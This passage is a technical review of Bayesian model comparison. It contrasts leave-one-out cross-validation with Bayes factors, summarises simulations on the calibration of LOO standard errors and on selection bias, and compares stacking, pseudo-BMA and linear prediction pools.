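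In their reply, Vehtari and colleagues also point out that the competing models end up making nearly the same predictions. After 1,000 white swans, the rival model with a uniform prior gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next swan is white. For the coin, they see little difference between reporting that the simple model is best and reporting that the flexible model is best with θ ≈ 1/2. They usually prefer the flexible model if it passes its checks, because fixing a parameter can understate the uncertainty.

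In an earlier blog post, *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Vehtari was surprised that the weights were so high. He expected values closer to 0.5 because the models predict almost the same, and he suspected that the idealised data favoured the simple model. The zero-mean example supports this suspicion. In large samples with variance 1, the simple model's lead is about 1 − ½nȳ², so it is largest when the sample mean is exactly zero. Over random data sets, the simple model's weight averages about 0.62.

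### A truth just short of the law

Vehtari and colleagues suggest a more revealing test, in which the simple model is almost true but not exactly. Suppose 99.9% of swans are white. A sample of 100 swans will be entirely white about 90% of the time. When it is, the law leads under LOO by 0.995, with a standard error of zero. Yet the law's elpd is minus infinity, because it gives probability zero to a swan of any other colour, while the uniform-prior rival's elpd is about −0.014 per swan.

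LOO fails here because it uses the observed swans to represent future ones, and none of the observed swans has the missing colours. The Bayes factor also favours the false law, by 101 to 1. But averaging the two models by their posterior probabilities, starting from even odds, still gives a non-white swan a chance of about 1 in 10,000, while stacking gives it none. In the blog post, Vehtari says he would not trust stacking with data like these and would insist on bringing in more model information.

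In the chance example, LOO is slow to favor the flexible model when the simpler model is only slightly wrong. If the true chance of heads is 0.51, about 2,500 tosses reduce the posterior standard deviation of θ to 0.01, but the flexible model's LOO lead reaches two standard errors only after roughly 40,000. Vehtari and colleagues say this kind of delay comes from not relying on any model to describe future data.

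### Weights that do not measure plausibility

In *Rejoinder*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019) ask whether two white swans are enough to establish that all swans are white. From those two observations, stacking would already give that law a weight of 1.

They add an example with 10 heads in 20 tosses and three models, which confine the chance of heads to the intervals 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1. Each model has a uniform prior on its interval. If the models' prior probabilities match the widths of the intervals, the middle model has a posterior probability of 0.99 but a stacking weight of zero.

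In the LOO forecasts, the middle model gives every left-out toss a probability of 0.479. The low model gives tails 0.776 and heads 0.221, and the high model does the reverse. An equal mixture of the low and high models gives every toss 0.498, so it predicts better than the middle model even though neither of its parts is plausible.

The example counts against treating stacking weights as evidence for theories, though Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that proponents of stacking do not suggest doing so. Ranking models by LOO is still reasonable here. From the same forecasts, LOO ranks the middle model first, with a lead of 2.9 over each of the others and a standard error of 2.9. That ranking is much less certain than the posterior probability suggests.

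### Does Bayes' rule need a true model?

In their rejoinder, Gronau and Wagenmakers also dispute the claim that posterior model probabilities require one of the candidate models to be true. They argue that these probabilities measure relative plausibility within a set of models chosen from background knowledge, and that nothing in Bayes' rule refers to the truth.

They also argue that the line between parameters and models is arbitrary. In one example, the chance that a transplanted tumour takes in a mouse is (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the number of genes involved, from 1 to 10. An analyst can treat k as one parameter or as a label for ten models, and Bayes' rule gives the same forecast either way. They conclude that anyone who rejects model probabilities because every model is false should also reject the posterior distributions that LOO uses.

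This is a fair challenge to anyone who accepts one kind of posterior as a statement of belief and rejects the other. It is a weaker challenge to LOO, which scores a posterior's forecast whether or not the posterior is a correct statement of belief.

Speaking of relative plausibility does not remove the overconfidence either. In the earlier example, a fair coin gave odds of 11 million to 1 between the candidates 0.4 and 0.6. Those odds are correct only for someone who is certain that one of the two is right, and using background knowledge to narrow the list to these candidates does not justify that certainty.

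Vehtari and colleagues also overstate their case in the preprint of their reply. They write that "marginal likelihood will always confidently select the wrong model" when none is right, while LOO can show that no single model is correct. But when one false model is strictly nearer to the source, LOO also eventually favours it by many standard errors, without showing that both models are poor.

Gronau and Wagenmakers also object that LOO uses later observations to predict earlier ones, even though the observations in every experiment come in some order. The objection matters for time series but not for exchangeable models, where the order of the data affects neither criterion.

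### One black swan

Danielle Navarro, a psychologist who also commented on the original article, doubts that one can learn much about either criterion from simple examples. In *Between the devil and the deep blue sea*, Navarro shows how easy it is to construct an embarrassing case by changing the swan example so that one swan is black and the rest are white. The law gives these data probability zero, so the Bayes factor rejects it with certainty in favour of the uniform-prior rival, even in a sample of a million swans. Navarro considers the law much closer to the truth than a model that began by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

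The law also fails under LOO, because it gives the left-out black swan probability zero and so a log score of minus infinity. The example therefore doesn't favor either criterion. Gronau and Wagenmakers reply that a single exception does refute a universal law, just as one even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would refute Goldbach's conjecture. They suspect that people who would keep the law have a third model in mind, "almost all swans are white", with a prior on the proportion of white swans concentrated near 1.

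Adding that model shows how differently the two criteria score a good hypothesis. Suppose its prior is Beta(100, 1) and the data are 999 white swans and one black one. The Bayes factor favours it over the uniform-prior model by 83 to 1. LOO favours it by only 0.09, because after 1,000 swans both models predict the next one almost equally well.

### Judging a hypothesis and predicting

Gronau and Wagenmakers say that mathematical psychology aims to understand phenomena, with prediction only a means to that end. For a researcher who asks whether a treatment leaves some mental process completely unchanged, "no effect" is a hypothesis in its own right, and evidence for it should build up as consistent data arrive. LOO limits the lead that this hypothesis can gain, which is a defect for that purpose. The limit doesn't matter to a forecaster, because after 1,000 white swans the law's advantage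 over the uniform-prior rival is 0.001 per swan, and a lead that kept growing would misstate the benefit of choosing the law.

Whether to prefer the more flexible model also depends on the aim. Preferring it protects a forecaster against understating uncertainty, but it doesn't help someone find out whether the extra parameter is zero.

Other points hold whether the analyst wants to test the law or to predict the next swan. A standard error of zero after 100 identical observations is misleading. Two white swans don't justify giving a black one probability zero. Extreme odds between two equally wrong models are also misleading.

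Navarro thinks both criteria miss much of what scientists want, because they assess predictions for data like those already collected. In a study by Navarro and Michael Lee, people rated the similarity of nine coloured shapes, and the best statistical account of the ratings placed the shapes in a four-dimensional space. Models of how people sort the same shapes into categories performed very badly with those four dimensions. They needed six, so that a single feature such as "circle or not" could guide the sorting.

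Evans (2020), in *What factors are most important in finding the best model*, replies that new contexts deserve no special status and that a model should account for all known data, which can be weighed together by quantitative comparison. This is a good argument against judging models only by a few striking patterns. But no score computed from the similarity ratings alone could have revealed the failure at sorting, so the analyst would have needed data from both tasks.

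### Hypotheses that do not overlap

In a commentary, Suyog Chandramouli and Richard Shiffrin proposed changing the hypotheses instead of the criterion. Gronau and Wagenmakers report that the commentary recommends comparing sets of distributions that do not overlap, using an interval instead of a single value, and shows that LOO is then consistent.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, one model confines the chance of heads to between 0.45 and 0.55, and the other covers everything outside that range. The second model's closest values to the truth are now 0.45 and 0.55, each with a KL divergence of 0.005 per toss, so the first model's LOO lead grows to about 50 after 10,000 tosses. If the true chance were exactly 0.55, the models would tie again.

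The remedy restricts which theories a researcher can compare. The talk abstract *How useful is posterior-predictive model assessment* compares a model that allows any set of preferences with one that allows only transitive ones (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). It reports that WAIC and LOO give the stricter model no advantage even when the data fit it. Users must then divide the possibilities into separate regions, even if nobody holds the corresponding theories. Gronau and Wagenmakers add that overlap can be hard to detect in complicated models, and that some point hypotheses may be exactly true. For example, if extrasensory perception does not exist and a computer shows exactly half of a set of pictures on each side of a screen in random order, people will guess the side correctly with probability exactly 1/2.

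### What a true candidate can show about false ones

An example in which one candidate is true can reveal behavior that does not depend on that candidate being true. In the zero-mean example, suppose the sample variance is 4 while both models still assume 1, so that neither is true. With a sample mean of exactly zero, the simple model's LOO lead still tends to a finite limit, 2.5 instead of 1, while the Bayes factor grows exactly as before. The contrast between the two criteria therefore extends to false models, as long as they tie in this way.

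The choice means something different when neither model is true. If the simple model is true, preferring the larger one is a mistake about the source of the data. If both are false and equally close to the source, an analyst who prefers the smaller one is choosing simplicity and needs a reason, such as cheaper measurements or an easier explanation. It may still make sense to ask whether the real mean is zero, but the answer no longer identifies a true model.

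A method that behaves well in these examples may also behave badly elsewhere. The Bayes factor supports the simple model more and more strongly in all three, but it is overconfident when two false models make different predictions. The examples also do not show how often exact ties occur, and even a small real effect of the extra parameter would break the tie.

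## Simulations in which the true source is known

Nobody can compute a model's elpd from real data, so the error in its LOO estimate is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the source, generates a data set from it, fits the models and computes LOO. The researcher then scores the fitted models on thousands of new data sets from the same source, which gives their elpd as precisely as needed. LOO's error is the difference between its estimate and this elpd. The results apply only to sources like the ones the researcher tried.

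Analysts have used a normal distribution to describe the uncertainty of cross-validation since at least the 1980s. Yet in a 2020 blog post, *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, Vehtari wrote that there had been surprisingly little theoretical analysis of whether this is valid.

### Testing the stated uncertainty

Sivula and colleagues simulated outcomes from a regression with two inputs,

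y = x₁ + βx₂ + noise

in which the inputs and the noise were standard normal. They compared a smaller model, which used only x₁, with a larger one that also used x₂. Both models estimated an intercept and the variance of the noise. The coefficient β controlled how much x₂ mattered, and the number of observations ranged from 16 to 1,024. In some runs they also moved one observation far away from the rest. They generated 2,000 data sets for each setting and used 4,000 further data sets to find the true elpd differences.

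For each data set, the LOO difference and its standard error define a normal distribution for the true difference. If this distribution is well calibrated, the true difference falls in its lowest tenth in 10% of data sets, in the next tenth in another 10%, and so on. Calibration was good when β was large and there were many observations. It was poor when the models made similar predictions, when the data contained an outlier that neither model could produce, and when there were few observations (roughly, under 100). The Bayesian bootstrap, which randomly weights the differences at individual observations instead of assuming normality, gave similar results.

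Sivula and colleagues repeated the simulation with more inputs, fixed inputs, grouped data, counts, a curved relationship and 10-fold cross-validation, using 1,000 data sets each time. The results mostly followed the same pattern.

### Models that make similar predictions

When β is zero, the larger model has a useless parameter. Sivula and colleagues proved that, in a simple case of this kind, the skewness of LOO's error tends to −2√2, or about −2.83, as the data accumulate. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution, so in this case the error does not become normal, however much data there is.

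The earlier example with a true mean of zero, which one model fixes and the other estimates, shows where this limit comes from. Let Z be the sample mean divided by its standard error, so that Z is standard normal. If the true variance is 1, as both models assume, then in large samples

- the smaller model's lead under LOO is 1 − ½Z²
- its true lead in elpd, over n new observations, is ½Z²
- LOO's error is therefore 1 − Z²

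The variable Z² has a mean of 1, a variance of 2 and a skewness of 2√2. LOO is therefore right on average, but its error has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a skewness of −2√2.

The standard error that an analyst would report is approximately |Z|:

| Sample mean, in standard errors from zero | LOO lead of the smaller model | Reported standard error | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
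| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

In the first row, LOO estimates a lead of almost exactly 1 with great confidence, although the models predict almost equally well. The last two rows quantify the earlier finding that LOO favours the larger model where that model predicts worst.

Sivula and colleagues present their calibration results as histograms, but in this example the large-sample formulas give percentages. Suppose the analyst reports the LOO difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which should contain the true difference in 95% of data sets. The result depends on how far the true mean is from zero:

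| True mean, in standard errors from zero | Average LOO lead of the larger model | Intervals that contain the true difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 72% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 83% |
| 3 | 4 | 90% |
| 5 | 12 | 93% |

If the true variance were 4 and the models still assumed 1, the error and the standard error would both be four times as large, so the intervals in the first row would still contain the true difference 66% of the time. The low coverage therefore comes from the similarity of the models, and it can be just as low whether or not one of them is true.

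Sivula and colleagues advise treating a LOO difference of less than about 4 as small. When the difference is that small, choosing either model is unlikely to reduce predictive performance much, so the poor calibration does little harm. They suggest that analysts may prefer the larger of two nested models, because its posterior shows what the data imply about the extra parameter. In the example, adding a useless parameter gives the larger model a LOO lead above 4 in only 0.16% of data sets.

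### Why the single-observation differences reveal so little

Sivula and colleagues show that a better estimate of the skewness would not fix the intervals, because the differences at single observations have little connection with the shape of the error.

In the example, the difference at observation i is −yᵢȳ plus much smaller terms, where ȳ is the sample mean. Within a data set ȳ is fixed, so these differences are as symmetric as the measurements. The skewness of the error appears only across data sets, as ȳ changes, so neither the normal approximation nor the Bayesian bootstrap can recover it from a single data set.

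The size of the error has a similar explanation. Both LOO and the true elpd difference change from one data set to the next, so

Var(error) = Var(LOO) + Var(elpd) − 2 Cov(LOO, elpd)

In the example, LOO and elpd each have a variance of ½ and their covariance is −½, so the error has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The reported standard error leaves out the variation in elpd and its negative correlation with LOO, and it is smaller than 1.41 in 84% of data sets.

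According to a forum post about the revised paper, *Revised Uncertainty in Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation based model comparison*, the reported uncertainty is a posterior for the unknown elpd difference, derived from a model of future data that makes minimal assumptions. A normal distribution approximates this posterior. The standard error therefore has a clear Bayesian interpretation, but the simulations show that this interpretation doesn't guarantee good calibration when the models are nearly tied.

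### Outliers that neither model can produce

When two models are similar, the LOO estimate of the difference between them is almost correct on average, but an outlier can bias it. Sivula and colleagues shifted the mean of one observation by 20 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. With 128 observations and β = 1, LOO then almost always selected the wrong model.

A rough calculation shows how this happens. Without the outlier, the larger model leaves a noise variance of about 1, and the smaller one, which lacks x₂, leaves about 2. The outlier raises these estimates to about 10.4 and 11.4. The comparison then has two parts:

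1. **The 127 ordinary observations.** The larger model predicts them slightly better, and its total lead on them is about 10, under both LOO and elpd.
2. **The outlier.** When LOO leaves it out, both models return to their small variances and predict it extremely badly. The larger model is more precise, so it scores about 37 less than the smaller one. But the models that the analyst will use have already seen the outlier and have wide predictive distributions. On a similar outlier in new data, the larger model scores only about 3 less.

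LOO therefore puts the smaller model ahead by about 27, although the larger one is really ahead by about 8. Leaving out the outlier removes the only evidence in the data that outliers occur.

This does not contradict the theorem that LOO is nearly unbiased for independent draws from one source, because every data set in the experiment was built to contain exactly one outlier. If outliers occurred at random, the errors would cancel when averaged over data sets with none, one or several, but that would not help an analyst whose only data set contains an outlier.

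A better estimate of the variance would not solve the problem either. Sivula and colleagues found that the standard error is sometimes too large when there is an outlier. In those cases, correcting it would narrow the interval around the wrong value and worsen calibration. They also proved that as the outlier moves further away, the bias can grow with the square of the distance, while the standard deviation grows at most linearly.

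The usual argument for leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) is that it doesn't require any of the candidate models to be true, but its estimate and standard error can both be misleading when the candidates are badly wrong. Sivula and colleagues therefore recommend checking the models against the data, and improving them if necessary, before comparing them.

Their example from a sleep study shows how much this can matter. The data are the reaction times of 18 people whose sleep was restricted to three hours a night for a week. One model gives each person a separate starting level, and a larger one also lets the effect of sleep loss differ between people. With normal errors, the larger model's LOO score was better by 12.7, with a standard error of 9.8, but model checks showed two clear outliers. When they replaced the normal errors with Student's t distribution, which allows occasional extreme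 values, the difference rose to 45.4, with a standard error of 8.5.

Switching to Student's t also improved the larger model's LOO by 41.7, with a standard error of 13.4. LOO could therefore identify the better error distribution even though one of the two models was misspecified. A large enough difference can be convincing despite misspecification. In another example, on the number of cockroaches caught in apartments, a simple Poisson model scored 4,633 below the best of three models, with a standard error of 685. That gap left no doubt about the ranking, even though the Poisson model was clearly misspecified.

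### Small data sets

With few observations, the standard error is a noisy estimate that is usually too small, though for some data sets it is too large. Sivula and colleagues illustrate this using data on the energy content of milk from 17 primate species. They compared a model with no inputs to one that used body mass and the share of the brain that is neocortex. The larger model scored 4.2 higher, with a standard error of 2.4, which gives it a 96% probability of predicting better. When they doubled the standard error as a rough precaution, the probability fell to about 81%.

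The two inputs were useful only together. Neither improved LOO by more than 0.6 on its own, but in the larger model the 95% posterior intervals for both coefficients excluded zero. In a simple model like this, the posterior can be more informative than LOO, because a LOO difference also contains the noise in the individual outcomes. *Uncertainty in Bayesian LOO-CV Model Comparison* (Vehtari and Bockting, 2025) later reworks the paper's examples with more model checking.

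### Choosing the best of many models

So far the analyst has compared only two models, but variable selection may involve hundreds, and the highest LOO score is then likely to be partly due to luck. McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, distinguish two consequences. Selection-induced bias is the amount by which the selected model's LOO score exceeds its true elpd, and it is usually positive even if every model's score is unbiased. Overfitting in selection is the amount by which the selected model predicts worse than the best available choice.

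Each simulation generated 100 observations and compared a model without inputs to models with one input each. Only one of these inputs had any effect, and its coefficient varied between simulations. With a single one-input model, the selection-induced bias was negligible. With 100 candidates, it became negligible only when the coefficient of the useful input exceeded about 0.3. The selected model still predicted almost as well as the best choice throughout, so the main harm in this experiment was an inflated estimate of performance.

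The formulas for a useless parameter show how large the inflation can be. Suppose an analyst tries 99 independent inputs, none of which has any effect. Each one improves LOO by ½Z² − 1, with a separate Z. In half of all data sets, the largest of the 99 values of |Z| exceeds 2.70. At that value,

- the winning input appears to improve the total log score by 2.6
- using it actually lowers the expected total by 3.6
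- the selection-induced bias is therefore 6.3

The last figure differs from the sum because of rounding. A real effect of 0.3 improves LOO by a little over 4 on average, which is usually more than the improvement from the best useless input. This is consistent with the threshold in the simulation.

The standard error gives some protection. For the winning input it is about 2.7, so the apparent lead is only one standard error. A useless input leads by more than two standard errors only if |Z| exceeds 4.45. With 99 such inputs, this happens in fewer than one data set in a thousand. An analyst who keeps the simpler model unless another leads by more than two standard errors will therefore rarely be misled in this example, despite the poor calibration. Sivula and colleagues report that a rule based on the standard error also avoided overfitting in McLatchie and Vehtari's comparison.

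### Estimating how much luck to expect

The established ways of correcting selection-induced bias require a lot of computation. In nested cross-validation, which Mervyn Stone proposed in 1974, the analyst leaves out part of the data, repeats the entire selection on the rest and scores the selected model on the part left out. This measures how well the selection procedure performs, but the number of fits grows with the square of the number of folds. Bootstrapping the results takes less computation but is still slow.

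McLatchie and Vehtari propose a correction that uses only the LOO differences that the analyst already has. They imagine that no candidate is better than the baseline, and that the K differences are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest difference to expect from luck is then approximately

σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2K))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. They estimate σ from the upper half of the differences, because the distribution is often skewed and only its upper tail affects the maximum.

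| Number of candidates | Largest difference to expect, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.29 |

If the best observed difference is below this threshold, the candidates are practically equivalent. For the 99 useless inputs, the estimate of σ is about 1.06 and the threshold is about 2.7, close to the typical winning lead of 2.6. In McLatchie and Vehtari's own simulations with no useful inputs, the formula closely matched the average winning lead over 100 data sets.

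The threshold differs from the selection-induced bias because it leaves out the amount by which the winner is really worse than the baseline. The method's assumptions can also fail. For example, candidates that share inputs have correlated scores, and the differences may have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. McLatchie and Vehtari provide a diagnostic for heavy tails, which needs at least 10 models, and recommend one of the slower methods if it gives a warning.

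The bias can build up when the analyst selects repeatedly. In forward search, the analyst adds inputs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the LOO score. Once the useful inputs are in the model, each further step can still find one that improves the score by chance. The score then rises above that of the full model before falling back to it. McLatchie and Vehtari treat this rise and fall as a sign of selection-induced bias, and use their correction to decide when to stop adding inputs.

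### Projection from a full model

An alternative is to avoid choosing by noisy scores. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection*, compared several Bayesian selection methods on practical problems. They found that the best predictions came from a full model that includes the uncertainty about which inputs matter, such as an average over all the candidates. If the analyst needs a smaller model, they recommend projection:

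1. Fit the full model, called the reference model, with sensible priors.
2. For each smaller model, find the parameter values whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to those of the reference model.
3. Choose the smallest model whose predictions are close enough to the reference model's.

In linear regression with normal errors, the second step amounts to fitting the smaller model to the reference model's predictions instead of the observed outcomes. Those predictions contain much less noise than the outcomes, so a useless input is less likely to look useful by chance.

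Piironen and Vehtari found that projection was substantially less prone to overfitting than choosing the model with the highest cross-validation score. It also generally did better than choosing the model with the highest posterior probability or keeping the inputs that were individually most probable. They still recommend cross-validation outside the search to decide how many inputs to keep and to measure how well the final model predicts.

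Projection requires a reference model that the analyst trusts, which makes the problem M-complete. If the reference model is wrong in an important way, the smaller models will reproduce its errors, and a close match between their predictions and those of the reference model will not reveal them. Checking the reference model is therefore even more important than checking the candidates in an ordinary comparison. McLatchie and Vehtari add that projection is unnecessarily complicated for comparing a handful of models, and that some types of model, including regression with Student's t errors, lack efficient projection methods.

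### Easy observations and a posterior that goes astray

In these experiments the posterior worked more or less as intended, but scoring it was difficult. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter, revised version 2017), Grünwald and van Ommen found a case in which the posterior moves away from the nearest model as data accumulate.

In this simulation, each observation depends on a fair coin toss. If it lands heads, the input x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is normal noise around zero. If it lands tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The candidates are polynomials of different degrees, each with the same noise variance at every x. All of them are wrong, because the real variance is zero for the tails observations and positive for the others. The candidate distribution nearest to the source in KL divergence is also the simplest,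 a flat line at zero with half the variance of the noise in the heads observations. It also gives the best predictions by squared error.

The observations at (0, 0) lie exactly on this line. Still, with 100 observations and polynomials up to degree 50, the posterior favoured curves that followed the noise and predicted badly. In the main experiments, which used many independent inputs instead of powers of x, the posterior favoured larger and larger models as the sample grew. Ordinary Bayesian inference performed very well when the source was changed to have constant variance.

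Their explanation is that an average of many bad models can score better than the best single model. Suppose the real noise has variance 1. Consider a collection of curves that all pass through zero at x = 0 but vary around zero with variance 1 at other inputs, and let each curve have a noise variance of 0.1. The average log scores per observation are:

| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Flat line with variance ½ (the nearest single distribution) | −1.07 |
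| One of the curves | −4.8 on average |
| Average of all the curves' predictive distributions | −0.59 |

The curves agree at x = 0 and disagree at other inputs, so their averaged forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere. This imitates the changing variance of the true source, which no single candidate can do. Grünwald and van Ommen call the effect hypercompression. The marginal likelihood adds up the log scores of averaged forecasts like these, so it can favor complex models even though nearly every curve in them is poor.

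Grünwald and van Ommen say the 2017 version shows that the standard theorems about convergence to the nearest parameter value do not apply to their regression. In a related experiment with a single large model, the posterior eventually converged to the nearest distribution, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

Their remedy, which Jewson also reviews, is to raise the likelihood to a power below one, which they call the learning rate. Their SafeBayes method tries several learning rates and compares how well each would have predicted the observations in sequence. With the 100 observations in the polynomial example, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4, and the resulting curve was close to the flat line. One version of SafeBayes scores parameter values drawn from the posterior individually instead of scoring their average. In the table, this would replace −0.59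 with −4.8, so the curves would lose their advantage.

SafeBayes had much lower squared error than ordinary Bayesian inference when the model was wrong, and did almost no worse when it was right. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had serious problems with these data, partly because of the choice of score. In a regression with fixed noise variance, cross-validation with squared error worked much like SafeBayes, but with the log score it did not work.

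Grünwald and van Ommen state that ordinary Bayesian inference is "just fine" for someone who wants a good log score. Their result is therefore an objection to assuming that a model with a high elpd will also estimate the regression line well or identify the nearest single distribution, but not to comparing fitted models by elpd, which measures the averaged forecast.

Half of the observations in the main experiment are identical points at (0, 0), which is unusual in real data. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried points close to (0, 0), and SafeBayes still consistently outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that further study is needed to find out whether ordinary Bayesian inference fails similarly on real data.

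## Experiments on weighting models instead of choosing one

In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulation, an average of many false models scored better than the best single one. When none of the models is true, averaging their forecasts may therefore work better than choosing one.

*Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the measurements come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. The candidate with mean 3 is closest to the source, with a KL divergence of 0.080, followed by the one with mean 4, with a divergence of 0.180. A mixture that gives these two models weights of 0.62 and 0.38 has a divergence of only 0.011.

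### Model averaging and stacking

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability:

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ p(Mₖ | y) p(ỹ | y, Mₖ)

As data accumulate, the weight of the model nearest the truth approaches one unless there is a tie, so averaging becomes equivalent to selecting that model. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* adds that this model may still be arbitrarily far from the truth.

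Stacking instead maximises the mixture's own leave-one-out score,

(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

over weights that are non-negative and sum to one. David Wolpert and Leo Breiman developed stacking in the 1990s for point predictions. Yao and colleagues extended it to whole predictive distributions.

Two models and five storms are enough to show how it works. Suppose model A gives every storm an 80% chance of passing the danger threshold, model B gives every storm 40%, and three of the five storms pass. Neither model estimates anything, so leaving out a storm does not change its forecasts. With weight w on A, the mixture gives a pass the probability 0.4 + 0.4w and a failure 0.6 − 0.4w. Stacking maximises

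3 log(0.4 + 0.4w) + 2 log(0.6 − 0.4w)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 3(0.6 − 0.4w) = 2(0.4 + 0.4w), so w = 0.5. The mixture then forecasts 60%, the observed frequency. It scores −3.37, compared with −3.89 for A and −3.77 for B.

### Pseudo-BMA and its bootstrap correction

Pseudo-BMA replaces the marginal likelihoods in BMA with LOO scores:

wₖ = exp(LOOₖ) / Σⱼ exp(LOOⱼ)

Gronau and Wagenmakers used these weights in the dispute over LOO. The formula ignores the uncertainty in the LOO scores, which pseudo-BMA+ takes into account with the Bayesian bootstrap:

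1. Draw random weights for the n observations, non-negative and summing to one, with every such set equally likely.
2. Recompute each model's LOO total with these weights, multiplied by n to keep the original scale.
3. Turn the totals into model weights with the pseudo-BMA formula.
4. Repeat many times and average the model weights.

This resembles bagged posteriors, which average posterior probabilities over resampled data sets. If 60% of later storms also pass the threshold, the weight on model A develops as follows:

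| Storms | Stacking | BMA (equal priors) and pseudo-BMA | Pseudo-BMA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 47% | 49% |
| 100 | 50% | 9% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 50% | almost 0 | 20% |

BMA and pseudo-BMA agree here only because neither model has free parameters. The bootstrap slows the shift of weight towards B but does not stop it, because pseudo-BMA+ still compares the individual models and does not score their mixture.

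### The experiments of Yao and colleagues

In the normal example, Yao and colleagues generated 500 data sets at each of several sample sizes and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations. Stacking had a higher average log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. BMA also sometimes favours the worse of two nearly tied models. With 200 measurements, it favours the model with mean 4 over the better one with mean 3 in about 8% of data sets.

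The experiments also included stacking of means, which minimises the squared error of the point forecast. Its point forecasts were good, but many sets of weights give the same mean and very different distributions. For example, putting 66% of the weight on the model with mean 1 and 34% on the model with mean 8 also gives a mean of 3.4, but the combined distribution has two peaks far from most of the data.

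Another run, with 15 measurements, included identical copies of the candidate with mean 4. Each copy received its own prior probability, so BMA put more weight on that mean and predicted worse. If the measurements average 3.4, the odds for mean 3 over mean 4 are 4.5 to 1, and five copies reverse them. Stacking is unaffected because copies do not change the set of possible mixtures. Supporters of BMA can respond with priors that divide the probability among similar models, as Edward George proposed, but the analyst must then decide which models count as similar.

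In the regression experiment, all 15 inputs affected the outcome and together explained four fifths of its variance. Each of the 15 candidate models used only one input, so none was true. For sample sizes from 5 to 200, Yao and colleagues compared seven methods on 100 simulated data sets with 200 test observations each. Stacking of predictive distributions scored best overall, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat pseudo-BMA, which performed about as well as BMA. BMA beat choosing a single model, but its advantage disappeared as its weights concentrated on one model.

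They then made the problem M-closed by letting the kth candidate use the first k inputs, so that the largest model was true. In the larger samples, most methods put nearly all their weight on that model, but BMA did not and predicted worse. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors on the coefficients, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. The last input has a coefficient of about 0.11. With 200 observations, including it raises the log likelihood by a little over 1 on average, while its wide prior lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 5. BMA should start to include it only after roughly 800 observations. This result is evidence against BMA with wide default priors in samples of this size, but it does not show that BMA fails in the long run when a candidate is true.

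Another simulation compared stacking and pseudo-BMA+ with a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. It used three candidate models, each with one input, and at most 50 observations. Stacking and pseudo-BMA+ both predicted better than the mixture model in every setting, and the mixture model took about 30 times as long to run.

The two real data sets illustrate the methods but do not test them, because Yao and colleagues report no scores on new data. The first has 94 observations on US Senate voting, to which they fit 48 regressions with different inputs. Two of the inputs are rival measures of how close voters are to the candidates' positions. In one version of the data, a regression on all the inputs gave the first measure a coefficient of −3.05, with a standard error of 1.32. The averaged coefficient was −0.22 under BMA and 0.00 under stacking, which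 gave almost no weight to any regression that included this measure.

The second data set extends the study of arsenic in Bangladeshi wells to 3,020 households and eight models. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic, and 0.09 to a simple logistic regression that the flexible model contains as a special case. The distance curve implied that, at short distances, households became more willing to switch wells as the safe well got further away. Mixing in the simpler model weakened this implausible pattern.

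### Pools of stock-market forecasts

Economists call a weighted average of predictive distributions a linear pool. Geweke and Amisano (2009) tested linear pools on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index in *Optimal Prediction Pools* (a working paper, published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2011). Six models forecast the return on each of 7,324 trading days from December 1976 to December 2005, using only the previous 1,250 days of data. The scores therefore do not depend on leaving out observations from the middle of a series.

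The simplest model treats returns as independent draws from one normal distribution. The GARCH models let volatility depend on recent returns. Among them, t-GARCH allows more extreme shocks, and EGARCH lets rises and falls have different effects. In the stochastic volatility model, volatility follows a random path of its own, and in the Markov mixture the market moves between hidden states.

| Model | Log score | Weight in the best pool | Loss to the pool if removed |
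|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0.417 | 15.51 |
| Markov mixture | −9,336.60 | 0.264 | 31.25 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.93 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | −10,570.80 | 0 | 0 |

The best pool, with weights chosen using the whole record, scored −9,264.83, which is 52.7 more than t-GARCH, the best single model. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights each day from past forecasts only, the pool scored −9,267.82, or 49.7 more than t-GARCH. On average, this pool gave each day's return a probability density about 0.7% higher than t-GARCH did. Equal weights on the three models in the best pool scored −9,265.62, so the exact weights hardly mattered once those models had been chosen.

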